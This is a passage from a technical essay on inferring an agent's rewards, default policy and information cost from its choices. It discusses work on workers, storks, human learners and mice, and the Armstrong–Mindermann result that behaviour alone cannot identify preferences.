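The method requires correct prior beliefs, tastes unrelated to the wage or the description, and some descriptions that bring the information cost arbitrarily close to zero. It also assumes a derived default. If the default were fixed, with constant log odds d of accepting, adding the reward term would give switch points with variance (1 + 3.29λ²)/δ², which rises with the information cost and so reverses the main prediction. Their mean would be −(α + λd)/δ, which changes with the cost unless d is zero, whereas in Wang's model it stays at −α/δ. An analyst who observes how workers respond to wages at several information costs can therefore tell a fixed default from a derived one.

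Wang applies the method to 137 postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk from 2017, in 35 groups of similar tasks. The estimated information cost is lowest, and close to zero, when a description specifies both what to do and how much work it involves. The fitted model predicts that halving the information cost would raise the average acceptance rate from 2.62% to 8.90% and lower the wage elasticity from 0.287 to 0.068. With only four kinds of description, the theorem also requires one of them to have a cost of exactly zero, so the data are better evidence about which descriptions have lower costs than about how low the lowest costs are. Workers may also prefer precisely described tasks for reasons other than clarity, which would violate the assumption about tastes.

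### Storks with different rewards and different costs

Animals can't report their preferences, and a researcher can't easily add a bonus to a migration route. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) instead uses differences between individuals. Its model sorts unlabelled paths into several reward classes and several levels of λ, which the paper calls temperature. Any reward can occur with any λ, so two birds can want the same thing but differ in how consistently they pursue it. In earlier methods that give every individual the same λ, that difference may appear as a difference in preference.

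The data are 140 yearly paths of 79 white storks. A standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of parameters favours a model with four reward classes and three levels of λ over models with a single λ. Younger birds are more likely to belong to a class that migrates southwest, and older ones to a class that stays in the north. Within a reward class, birds with a higher λ change direction more and tend to be farther ahead along the route.

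Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long paths identify the classes under conditions that include a known, shared environment and rewards with a fixed centre and scale. The model also rewards entropy, so its default policy is uniform, and a bird that processes no information is equally likely to fly in any direction or stay put.

A shared habit would make the classification wrong. Suppose three birds have the habit agent's 90% default of flying south and its mild preference for staying, and differ only in λ. With λ of 2, 0.5 and 0.25, they fly south 86%, 64% and 26% of the time. An analyst who assumes a uniform default will conclude that the first two prefer to fly south and the third prefers to stay, although all three have the same reward. She will also estimate that the first bird's λ is about a third of the second's, when it is four times as large, because she mistakes the first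 bird's habit for strong pursuit of reward.

The four reward classes may therefore include differences in cost. The older storks may stay in the north because they like it there or because they stayed the year before. A stork that copies its flock without weighing the alternatives would also look like one with a low λ.

The crossed structure could help fix this problem. For a single choice, two rewards at two costs give four sets of log odds. Comparing the two costs within a reward class removes a shared default and shows the direction of the reward. Comparing the two rewards at one cost also removes the default and, because the rewards have a fixed scale, gives λ. A model of this kind could then estimate the shared default instead of assuming a uniform one, although it would still have to assume that birds with different rewards and costs have the same habits.

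The table lists what each change separates when everything else stays the same and the observer knows the resulting behaviour exactly.

| What the observer changes | What it separates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|
| A known bonus for one option | λ from the scale of reward | Reward and default |
| λ, in a known direction, for a single choice | The sign of the preference from the default | The size of the preference |
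| λ, between two known values, for a single choice | The reward gap from the default | Nothing, apart from the overall level of reward |
| A bonus crossed with two unknown costs, for a single choice | The reward gap, the default and both values of λ | Nothing, apart from the overall level of reward |
| The discount factor or the dynamics, with λ known | Present reward from future value | Reward and default, recovered only as r + λ log π0 |
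| λ, between two known values, when actions have consequences | The default from everything else | Present reward and future value |
| λ, between two known values, and then the dynamics or discount factor | Reward, default and future value | A constant, and any reward from things the agent can't influence |

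## Fourth view: behaviour alone never settles it

The crossed design lets the analyst estimate the default and the information cost because she assumes that the agent maximizes reward net of that cost. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. People forget things, plan badly and misjudge probabilities in systematic ways, so anyone who wants to learn what they value also has to learn how they reason. On this view, behaviour can't reveal both, however many situations the observer sees.

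### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward, R, and a planner, p. The reward gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. In the model used so far, the planner consists of the default policy, λ and the rule that the agent maximizes its objective.

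Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every state can't rule out any reward, because for any reward R, a planner that ignores R and always returns the agent's policy π fits the behaviour. The earlier algebra gave a similar result by letting the analyst choose the default policy, but this argument doesn't depend on any formula for how agents choose.

The observer can still predict behaviour perfectly. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that when two theories always make the same predictions, data never change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction. The difference matters once someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant must choose A or B for the agent and knows only that each is worth between −1 and 1. Always choosing A could lose 2 units, if A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. Choosing at random limits the expected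 loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A simple pair in this sense need not be plausible or easy to understand. The measure depends on the programming language, so they assume a reasonable one, in which a few basic operations take little code. Their argument has three steps.

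1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Short additions also turn a program for the policy into a program for a compatible pair. One such pair has zero reward and a planner that always returns π. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to the rest, with a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A third has the negative of that reward and a planner that takes the action with the lowest.
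3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

A similar trick reverses any pair. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program is about as long. So even an observer who had found the right pair could not use simplicity to distinguish it from one in which the agent wants the opposite.

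Two pairs that are "about as long" as each other can still differ in probability, because the standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit. If the reversed pair were ten bits longer, it would be 1,024 times less likely. But reversing a pair twice returns the original, so which of the two is shorter depends on the details of the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so they seem to add information that the policy doesn't contain.

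This is the weakest part of the argument. A very complex pair of planner and reward can still be the shortest way to generate the policy if the brain really does contain something like a reward and a planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because their programs would have to include the reasonable pair to generate the policy. But the reversed pair would still be about as short as the reasonable one, so program length still wouldn't determine the sign of the reward.

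Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't penalize the zero-reward pair, because its planner never looks at the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a hybrid could still qualify. In one such hybrid, a café customer would act from pure habit on weekdays and pure preference at weekends.

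### The degenerate pairs in this model

Each degenerate pair has a counterpart in the choice formula. The table shows these counterparts for the earlier agent that picks A 80% of the time, along with one more account that also reverses the reward.

| Account | Default probability of A | λ | Reward gap, A over B | Allowed by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 80% | Any positive value | 0 | Yes |
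| Uniform default | 50% | 1 | +1.386 | Yes |
| Reversed reward, negative cost | 50% | −1 | −1.386 | No |
| Reversed reward, strong habit | 94% | 1 | −1.386 | Yes |

The zero-reward account describes the pure-default agent, and the uniform-default account describes the preference agent. Nothing in the model excludes either. The zero-reward account doesn't exactly match Armstrong and Mindermann's zero-reward pair, because an agent with an 80% default would still respond if its reward changed, whereas their planner ignores rewards altogether. The model's planner approaches theirs as λ goes to infinity.

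The negative-cost account fits the behaviour because the formula contains only the ratio r/λ, which stays the same when both signs flip. The model excludes this account because λ is the cost of information and must be positive. Flipping both signs also flips the sign of the whole objective, so the policy that maximized it now minimizes it. Jarrett and colleagues allow negative values in their general framework and call such an agent "disutility-seeking", but in their experiments they estimate the logarithm of λ, which restricts λ to positive values.

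Banning negative costs doesn't settle the sign of the reward, as the last row shows. For a single choice, anyone can reverse the reward and keep λ positive by replacing the default with

π0′(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(2r(a)/λ)

The new default cancels the reversed reward and restores the original behaviour. In this example, the default changes from even odds to 16 to 1 in favour of A. Reversing the reward and adjusting the default in this way takes little code, and doing it twice returns the original default and reward. Simplicity is therefore no basis for choosing between the two accounts, even within the model.

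### What the crossed design assumes

Observing the agent at a second information cost separates most of these accounts, as long as the reward and the default stay the same. At λ = 2, the habit agent picks A 85.7% of the time. The zero-reward account predicts 80%, the uniform-default account 66.7% and the strong-habit account 88.9%, so this observation rules out all three.

A negative cost is harder to exclude. An agent with the habit agent's 90% default but the opposite reward, so that it prefers A by 0.811, behaves the same as the habit agent at both costs if its λ is −1 and then −2. Only the bonus distinguishes them. Adding one unit to the reward of A at λ = −1 should cut the share of A to 60%, whereas the habit agent's share rises to 91.6%. But that prediction assumes the bonus is good for the agent. If the bonus were bad for it by the same amount, the reversed account would fit all four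 observations. The crossed design therefore identifies the sign of the reward only if the analyst assumes that a bonus is a benefit. Few people would dispute that assumption about money, but the agent's choices don't establish it.

If the default can change with the conditions, an agent with zero reward can fit the habit agent's behaviour exactly. Its default would be 80% in one condition, 91.6% with the bonus, 85.7% at the higher cost and 90.8% with both changes. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework allows this because a condition is another feature of the state, and a planner can do anything in any state. For the same reason, they say observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

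### Replies, and what each one assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers can infer preferences only by making normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that they cannot deduce from behaviour.

The most direct response is to restrict the planners in advance. Jarrett and colleagues accept the impossibility result and fix some quantities before fitting the rest, as in their study of doctors. They call the fixed quantities normative, which makes explicit a choice that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. For any ambiguity that remains, they suggest Bayesian inference. But explanations that produce the same behaviour fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the analyst's prior.

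Even a correct restriction can leave a normative question open. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that only exponential discounting ensures that preferences never reverse merely because time has passed. An analyst who correctly models the gym member described earlier must still decide whether to respect the member's preference from before or after signing up.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from many tasks instead of specifying it. They simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, in small grid worlds, and trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They note that this isn't enough, because an agent that perfectly maximizes R behaves the same as one that perfectly minimizes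 −R in every grid. So they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some tasks.

When the network learned the planner and the rewards together, with neither a near-optimal starting planner nor any known rewards, planning with the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum on average. Starting from a near-optimal planner raised this to 86%, and supplying some known rewards raised it to 90%. Yet the version with neither addition predicted behaviour best. For an optimal agent, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, against 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. A model can therefore predict behaviour well in changed surroundings while getting the reward almost entirely wrong.

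These are early results from simulated agents, and the networks of the time planned poorly. For an optimal agent, inference with an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. Better networks could close that gap, but they would still need one of the added assumptions.

In the café, knowing some rewards would mean finding two dishes that are equally good for the customer. Her choices between them would reveal her default. If the same default applied to her other choices, the analyst could then subtract it from those. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

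Another response is to use evidence other than choices, such as the customer saying, after some thought, that she would rather have soup. But a complete policy already includes what she says when someone asks, and a planner could produce that answer whether or not it is true. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies in which people's reports of their values changed with the order of the questions, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An analyst who relies on what people say after reflection has to assume that certain statements, made under certain conditions, express what they want.

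The observer could also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her action is the same either way, but the observer could tell which explanation is right from the algorithm that produced it.

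A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, describes a short rule for such an inspection. The rule searches an agent's code for a component that assigns a number to each history, a second component that uses those numbers to choose actions, and a guarantee that the agent acts in this way. It could find a reward far more complex than the rule itself, but the post acknowledges that on a human brain the rule would find nothing and return a reward of zero. As described, the rule would also accept a second component that always picks the action with the lowest number, so the observer must still assume that the agent seeks what the numbers measure. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that the parts of a program may not be what their names suggest.

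### Is invariance a fact or a choice?

Supporters of the third view can reply that an experiment could refute the claim that the reward and default stay constant. Crossing three costs with three bonuses gives nine choice shares and only five unknowns, which leaves four checks on that claim. The unknowns are the reward gap, the default and three values of λ. For instance, the habit agent should pick A 88% of the time at λ = 4 without a bonus. If it picked A only 80% of the time, the analyst would know that something had changed, but not whether the agent's default had fallen to 83% or its preference for B had become four times as strong.

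Even if the agent passes every check, an account with zero reward and a separate default in each condition can be almost as simple as the five-number account. It looks contrived when the defaults are listed, because it then uses nine numbers where five would do. But Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity argument still applies, because a short program can calculate the nine defaults from the same five numbers and label the results as defaults. This program will be barely longer than the one for the five-number account. Simplicity is a reason to prefer the five-number formula to an arbitrary table, but it doesn't determine which of the five numbers represents what the agent wants.

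Experiments can test invariance, meaning whether one gap and one default predict the agent's choices in every condition, and the fourth view gives no reason to doubt that they could. The two views therefore disagree about the further step of calling the gap the agent's reward and the default something an assistant may override.

That step has a behavioural basis. The bonus that cancels the habit agent's reward gap doesn't depend on the information cost, whereas cancelling the pull of its default would take a bonus on B of 2.2 at λ = 1 and 4.4 at λ = 2. An analyst who assumes that money is good for the agent, and that anything that trades against money at a fixed rate is too, can use this difference to tell the reward gap from the default. Someone who thinks that keeping up a habit can be worthwhile in itself could accept all of these measurements and still reject the assumption.

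## Do the default and the information cost stay fixed when conditions change?

The third view relies on comparing conditions. The crossed design gives the right answer only if the reward gap and the default are the same at both information costs, and if the bonus does not change λ.

Earlier examples gave reasons to doubt that either the default or the information cost stays fixed. A derived default changes with the rewards and λ, and a fixed capacity implies a λ that changes with the task. If real agents are like this, an experimenter will misread some of their choices, and the size of her mistake depends on which assumption fails.

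### A default that follows the payoffs

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extends the derived default to an agent that acts repeatedly while the state of the world changes. The agent can gather costly information before each action. Its choices match those of a dynamic logit model, the standard econometric model of repeated choice, except that each action's payoff includes an extra term, λ log q. Here q is the agent's "predisposition" toward the action, meaning its average probability of taking that action given its past actions and anything it has learned for free. The term penalizes rare actions, because the agent takes them only after gathering information that makes them attractive.

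An econometrician who fits an ordinary dynamic logit model to this agent's choices will get payoff estimates that include the penalty. As in the one-period case, the model will fit perfectly but mispredict how the agent responds when a payoff changes, because the agent's predisposition will change too.

In the 2016 version of their paper, Steiner and colleagues apply this to Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines. A simplified, single-choice example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 10% of engines are worn. Replacing a worn engine is worth 3 more than keeping it, replacing a sound one is worth 2 less, and λ = 1. Solving the two equations for the derived default gives an average replacement rate of 6.9%. If the price of an engine then rises by 0.5 and the default is held at 6.9%, the formula gives a replacement rate of 5.3%. But the best default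 also falls, which brings the actual rate down to 2.8%. The higher price discourages the company both from buying engines and from checking whether it needs them. Steiner and colleagues conclude that Rust's method will underestimate how strongly demand responds to price if information is costly.

They make a similar point about migration. Kennan and Walker estimated surprisingly high costs of moving to another part of the United States. Since few people move, some of that cost may be the penalty for taking a rare action. A subsidy for moving would then have a larger effect than the estimates imply, because it would also give people a reason to find out about wages elsewhere.

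An analyst who observes the states can remove the penalty by the second view's method, but only if the default really is derived.

### A status quo bias without a taste for the status quo

Steiner and colleagues' simplest example has two periods. In each, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns 1 if its choice matches the state. The first state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second differs from it with probability ρ. There is no discounting, and λ = 1.

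Let q be the agent's predisposition to repeat its first action. The value of the second period, net of information costs, is V₁ = log(qe + 1 − q) if the first action matches the new state and V₀ = log(q + (1 − q)e) if it doesn't. The best q maximizes

exp( 1 + (1 − ρ)V₁ + ρV₀ ) + exp( (1 − ρ)V₀ + ρV₁ )

The log odds of a correct first choice are 1 + (1 − 2ρ)(V₁ − V₀). Solving at three values of ρ gives the following behaviour.

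| Chance that the state changes | Correct in period 1 | Correct in period 2 | Repeats its first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| 30% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 50% |

When the state changes only 10% of the time, the agent gathers information once and never reverses its choice. Steiner and colleagues find that this happens whenever ρ, the probability of a change, is below about 0.16. The agent learns more in the first period because it can use that information twice, and afterwards a change is too unlikely to justify gathering more. The agent's reward contains no preference for the status quo, though an observer who sees the agent keep its choice after the state has changed might infer one.

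With ρ at 30%, the agent repeats its action 73% of the time, and the log odds of its predisposition to repeat are 0.98. An econometrician who fits an ordinary logit model would report a switching cost of 0.98, almost as much as the agent earns for being right. If the two states then became independent, she would predict a repeat rate of 69%, but the actual rate would be 50%.

### When a higher cost moves the default

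Under the third view, if an agent picks an option more often when the information cost rises, it prefers the other option. This test of the direction of preference assumes a fixed default, and it can fail badly when the default is derived.

In the earlier task, three states are equally likely. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in two of them, and action 2 earns it in the third. When λ rises from 1 to 1.2, the agent takes action 1 more often in the states where action 1 earns the reward, 96.5% of the time instead of 94.4%. The test would imply that the agent prefers action 2 in those states, although action 1 earns 1 more there. The agent takes action 1 more often because its derived default probability rises from 86% to 92%, which outweighs the weaker influence of reward.

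An experimenter who knew both values of λ and solved for the gap would get −2.97 instead of +1, and in the third state −4.97 instead of −1. As in the café example, she would still be right that the gap differs by 2 between the states.

An experimenter could reduce the problem by changing the information cost briefly and without warning, so that the default has no time to adjust. Giving the agent some information for free, instead of making information cheaper, has a different side effect. In a longer version of Steiner and colleagues' example, the agent sees its payoff after each choice, which gives it some free information about the state. It gathers less information now because it expects more for free later, and in their numerical example its choices become less accurate as the feedback becomes more informative. The agent is still better off overall because it saves on information costs.

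### Which occasions the average covers

To calculate a derived default, an analyst has to decide which occasions to average over. In Steiner and colleagues' model, the average covers the states the agent can't tell apart without an information cost when it chooses, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Remembering its own past actions has no information cost, so the agent has a separate default after each of them.

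An analyst who estimates the default by averaging behaviour over too many situations will infer the wrong rewards. In the two-period example with ρ at 30%, the agent takes each action half the time overall, and a correct choice in the second period is worth 1 whether it repeats the first action or switches. An analyst who used 50/50 as the second-period default would infer that a correct choice is worth 1.98 when it repeats the first action and 0.02 when it switches.

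A different error arises when an agent forms its default in one place and an analyst observes the agent in another. The café customer from the second view faced warm and cold days equally often, and her default was 80% sandwich. At λ = 1, she preferred soup by 0.54 on cold days. Suppose she moves to a town where half the days are cold and half are snowy, and that she prefers soup by 1.39 when it snows. If she keeps her old default, she orders the sandwich on 70% of cold days and 50% of snowy ones, or 60% overall. An analyst who takes that 60% as her default will calculate a gap of +0.44 on cold days and conclude that she prefers the sandwich.

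Once she adapts fully, she stops ordering sandwiches, because soup is better on every kind of day in the new town. The share of her orders that are sandwiches falls from 60% to zero, even though her rewards and λ stay the same. An analyst who didn't know about the move might think her tastes had changed.

How long such a mismatch lasts depends on how quickly the default adjusts. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, simulate learning agents whose default is a running average of their past actions, with a fixed weight on the latest one. The old default's share of the average would fall to half after 69 choices if that weight were 1%, and after 693 choices if it were 0.1%.

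Wu and Sims trained their agents on a series of 20 related grid worlds, with 100 episodes in each, and set λ to values from 0 to 5. When the world changed, agents with a low λ lost more return than agents with a high λ, but they eventually reached a higher return in the new world. These results don't isolate the effect of an outdated default, because the agents also carried over what they had learned about the value of each action. At the highest values of λ, some agents did better just after a change than just before it, which Wu and Sims attribute to slow learning still under way.

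### The stakes test

An experimenter can distinguish a fixed cost per unit of information from a fixed capacity by multiplying every reward by a known factor m and leaving everything else unchanged.

With a fixed price and a fixed default, the log odds of A become

m × gap / λ + log odds of A under the default

Only the first term changes, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving λ. With two levels of stakes, the experimenter has two equations and can solve them for the default and the ratio of the gap to λ. For the habit agent, the log odds fall from 1.386 to 0.575 when the stakes double. The difference, −0.811, is the ratio of the original gap to λ. Subtracting it from 1.386 gives the default's log odds, 2.197, which correspond to a probability of 90%.

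Multiplying every reward by m doesn't change which policies fit within a fixed capacity, or which of them is best. As in the lunch example, the agent's choices therefore stay the same and its implied λ rises by a factor of m. The experimenter learns that the agent has a fixed capacity, but nothing about its default.

The table applies this to the earlier agents that pick A 80% of the time. In the last two columns, the experimenter adds a bonus of 1 to A before multiplying.

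| Agent | Normal stakes | Stakes × 2 | Stakes × 4 | Bonus on A | Bonus on A, stakes × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit agent, λ = 1 | 80% | 64.0% | 26.0% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| Preference agent, λ = 1 | 80% | 94.1% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| Pure default, λ = 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 91.6% | 96.7% |
| Habit agent, capacity 0.04 nats | 80% | 80% | 80% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Preference agent, capacity 0.19 nats | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

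The pure-default agent also doesn't respond to higher stakes, because it is indifferent between the options, and multiplying a reward difference of zero leaves it at zero. A lack of response therefore indicates a fixed capacity only if the agent isn't indifferent. Adding the bonus removes this ambiguity, because the pure-default agent then prefers A and responds to higher stakes.

When the habit agent has only two options and a fixed capacity for each choice, it moves as far as it can toward the better option, however small the advantage. As the bonus on A grows, the agent's share of A therefore stays at 80% until the bonus reaches 0.811, then jumps to 97.6%. The bonus at which the jump occurs equals the reward gap between the options. The default is 90%, the only policy equally far, in nats, from 80% and 97.6%. A graded bonus can therefore reveal the default even when the stakes test can't,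 although a capacity shared across many choices would blur the jump.

An experimenter who didn't realize this and used the crossed design would get the size of the preference wrong. Suppose a distraction reduces the habit agent's capacity so that it chooses A 85.7% of the time instead of 80%. The standard calculation then gives a gap of −0.29 instead of −0.81, though its 89% estimate of the default is close. The sign is right because reducing capacity moves the agent toward its default, as raising the price does. The direction test therefore works for either kind of limit, provided the default is fixed.

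A stakes test has to scale all rewards by the same factor, including the value of finishing early or avoiding effort. If only the money doubles, its value relative to effort changes, and even an agent with a fixed capacity may change its choices. Some agents may have both an information cost and a capacity limit. They would respond to higher stakes at first and then stop, so an experimenter needs at least three levels of stakes. If an agent has a fixed information cost but a derived default, higher stakes move the default, which leads to the same errors as changing λ.

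### What moves in experiments

The following experiments vary how often states occur, how many states there are, which actions are rewarded and how long people have to respond. None of them multiplies all the rewards by a common factor.

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online to learn which of three keys was correct for each of three images. In their first task, each image had one best key and two inferior keys that were equally likely to be rewarded, so choices between the inferior keys reveal the default. When all the images were equally common, people had no systematic preference between the two. When one image appeared 60% of the time, they favoured that image's best key even when they saw the other images. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations.

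In the second task, one key was always rewarded for every image, and two of the images had another key that was rewarded just as reliably. People favoured the shared key for those two images by about 0.3 standard deviations. So the same people had different defaults in blocks of roughly 100 trials, short enough to matter in a crossed experiment. But they may also have learned that the shared key was generally good and relied on that when unsure about an image. That would be a mistaken estimate of reward rather than a default with a lower information cost.

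The third task kept the rewards the same and cut the time limit from two seconds to one. People's policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation, and they made more errors in favour of the most common key. A higher λ or a lower capacity would produce this pattern with a fixed default, and a derived default would strengthen it. Comparing two equally rewarded keys could distinguish a fixed default from a derived one, because with a fixed default the time limit would not change the odds of choosing one key over the other.

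Lai and Gershman also compared models with a constant λ to models that adjust λ to meet a capacity, a target reward or both. The models' statistical scores were close, but Lai and Gershman preferred the version with both because it best reproduced how choices changed during learning. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't settle whether people have a constant λ or a capacity limit.

More direct evidence comes from Gershman and Lai, who reanalysed choices by 49 patients with schizophrenia and 36 healthy people who learned the correct key for between two and six images at a time. As a fixed capacity predicts, average policy complexity did not rise or fall steadily with the number of images. Yet a model with a constant λ fit the choices decisively better than one with a constant capacity. They explain the conflict by calculating that, at the complexity people reached, a fixed capacity would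 require almost the same λ for every number of images. The experiment could therefore barely distinguish the two models.

Patients had lower policy complexity and a higher fitted λ. Gershman and Lai suggest that this may reflect a reasonable trade-off between reward and effort rather than an impairment, and note that the difference matters for treatment. But only the ratio of reward to λ can be inferred from choices. Patients may have a higher information cost, or they may care less about being told they were correct, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The default hardly moved for most people in this study.

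Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people more actions to choose from. Each of six images had its own key, which earned 1 for that image and lost 0.18 for any other. A seventh, safe key always earned 0.2. Each person had deadlines of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds in separate blocks of 96 trials, and lost 1 for missing a deadline. They excluded 26 of the 101 people recruited for missing too many deadlines, so the remaining 75 may cope with time pressure better than most.

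With shorter deadlines, people used simpler policies, chose the safe key more often and used fewer different keys. The number of keys used had a correlation of 0.67 with policy complexity. Liu and Gershman interpret this as people not considering some actions. In the model, an action that a person doesn't consider has a default probability of zero, so a deadline meant to raise the information cost may also have changed the default. But with only 96 trials, some keys may have gone unused because people chose them rarely, not because they had excluded them.

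Limited information doesn't explain all of Liu and Gershman's results. Thirteen people earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time, even though they used six or seven keys. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people remembered the rewards poorly. If so, an analyst who used the true rewards would mistake bad memory for a high information cost.

### Mice and dopamine

Brain activity might provide a measure of the information cost that doesn't depend entirely on choices. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, reanalysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right. The pattern's contrast varied, and in each block of trials a correct response on one side earned twice as much water as on the other.

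The mice earned close to the most that their policy complexity allowed, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. Their choices were biased toward the side they chose more often in that session, and a model without this bias fit much worse. Gershman and Lak estimated the default separately for each session and fitted λ to the choices, so their analysis allows both to vary and doesn't test whether either is constant. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of raising the stakes, because only one side's reward doubled. If a mouse adjusted its default whenever the better-paid side changed, averaging over the whole session would combine several defaults into one.

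They then looked at dopamine activity when the mouse received its reward. Dopamine responses usually follow the difference between actual and expected reward. Here they were also weaker after actions with a high information cost, measured as log [π(a|s)/P(a)], as one would expect if the brain subtracts the cost from the reward when it learns. The cost and the amount of water were correlated at 0.53, which makes their effects harder to separate, but including the cost still improved the model substantially.

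If the brain does subtract the cost in this way, dividing the cost's effect on dopamine by the reward's effect would give λ in units of water. An experimenter could then compare λ across conditions without fitting it to choices. Gershman and Lak take a step toward this by showing that dopamine responded more strongly to water in sessions where the λ fitted to behaviour was lower. But the correlation was only 0.33, and they still calculated the cost from the choices and an assumed default, so the measure isn't fully independent of the choices.

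### Response times as evidence of cost

Response times are easier to collect. If each nat of departure from the default takes a fixed amount of time, slower choices should have a higher information cost, and an observer could measure that cost from response times.

Researchers have mostly used choices to explain response times rather than using response times to check what they infer from choices. Wu and Sims define an agent's reaction time as a baseline plus a multiple of its divergence from the default, so reaction time and divergence agree by construction in their simulations. Lai and Gershman build a similar relationship into the model they fit jointly to choices and response times. Liu and Gershman find that people took about 0.27 seconds longer for each extra bit of policy complexity, but they calculate complexity from the choices, and their deadlines limited both complexity and time.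 The analyses of schizophrenia and of mice don't use response times.

A slow response doesn't necessarily indicate a low capacity, either. In another example from Steiner and colleagues, an agent can process up to κ nats in each period and pays c for each period it waits before choosing between two options. Rearranging their solution gives the average number of periods until it decides:

[ log 2 − H(g) ] / κ,  where g = exp(κ/c) / (1 + exp(κ/c))

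Here g is the probability of a correct choice and H(g) is the entropy of being right or wrong. With c = 0.02 and a limit of nine periods, an agent with κ = 0.02 takes 5.5 periods on average and is right 73% of the time. At κ = 0.05 it takes 8.5 periods and is right 92% of the time, and at κ = 0.07 it takes 8.0 periods and is right 97% of the time. An agent with very little capacity decides quickly because it would learn too little by waiting. Response times therefore need to be read alongside accuracy.

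Response times could be most useful for comparing actions in the same state. Lai and Gershman assume that the time a choice takes rises with log [π(a|s)/π0(a)], using the derived default for π0, and with the entropy of the policy in that state. The entropy is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the log ratio can make one action slower than another. Under the choice formula, the log ratios for A and B differ by exactly the reward gap divided by λ. The habit agent should therefore take longer when it picks B, and the preference agent should take longer when it picks A, although both pick A 80% of the time. At 0.27 seconds per bit, the differences would be about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds.

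Response times would reveal the sign of the preference in a single setting, without a bonus or a change in cost. This assumes that people are slower when they move away from their default toward something they prefer. If people are faster when they choose what they like, the same response times would imply the opposite preference. An experimenter could first test the assumption by setting the rewards of several options herself, training people to favour one of them, and then timing their choices.

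## Is a habit a reward, a default or something else?

Someone who has practised a choice tends to repeat it. The model treats this tendency as part of the default policy, but she may instead enjoy repeating the choice, or practice may strengthen a process that takes no account of reward. The difference matters for an assistant choosing on her behalf, because if she enjoys the routine, overriding her usual choice would deprive her of that enjoyment.

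### Three terms in the log odds

Suppose the café customer usually orders the sandwich, A, and not the soup, B. Each explanation adds a different repetition term to the reward gap in her log odds:

log odds of A = [r(A) − r(B)] / λ + repetition term

| Account | Repetition term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | κ/λ | κ is the pleasure of having the usual |
| Default | log [π0(A)/π0(B)] | Following the default uses no information |
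| Habit | θ[H(A) − H(B)] | H is a strength that grows with use, and θ is its weight |

One version of the reward account doesn't assume that people enjoy repetition. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes a theory in which people learn an action's long-run value from past rewards, store it, and act on it without considering what they currently need. On this theory, the customer orders the sandwich because of its past value to her.

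The best-developed version of the default account is the derived default. Gershman (2020) used it in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* to explain why people repeat actions that no longer earn the most reward. In this theory, log P(a) should enter the choice rule with a weight of exactly one, which determines the size of the effect as well as its direction. Gershman estimated the weight for 91 people learning which key went with each image and for 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. It fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of the first group and 96% of the second, and a model that fixed the weight at one did better than a model that let it vary.

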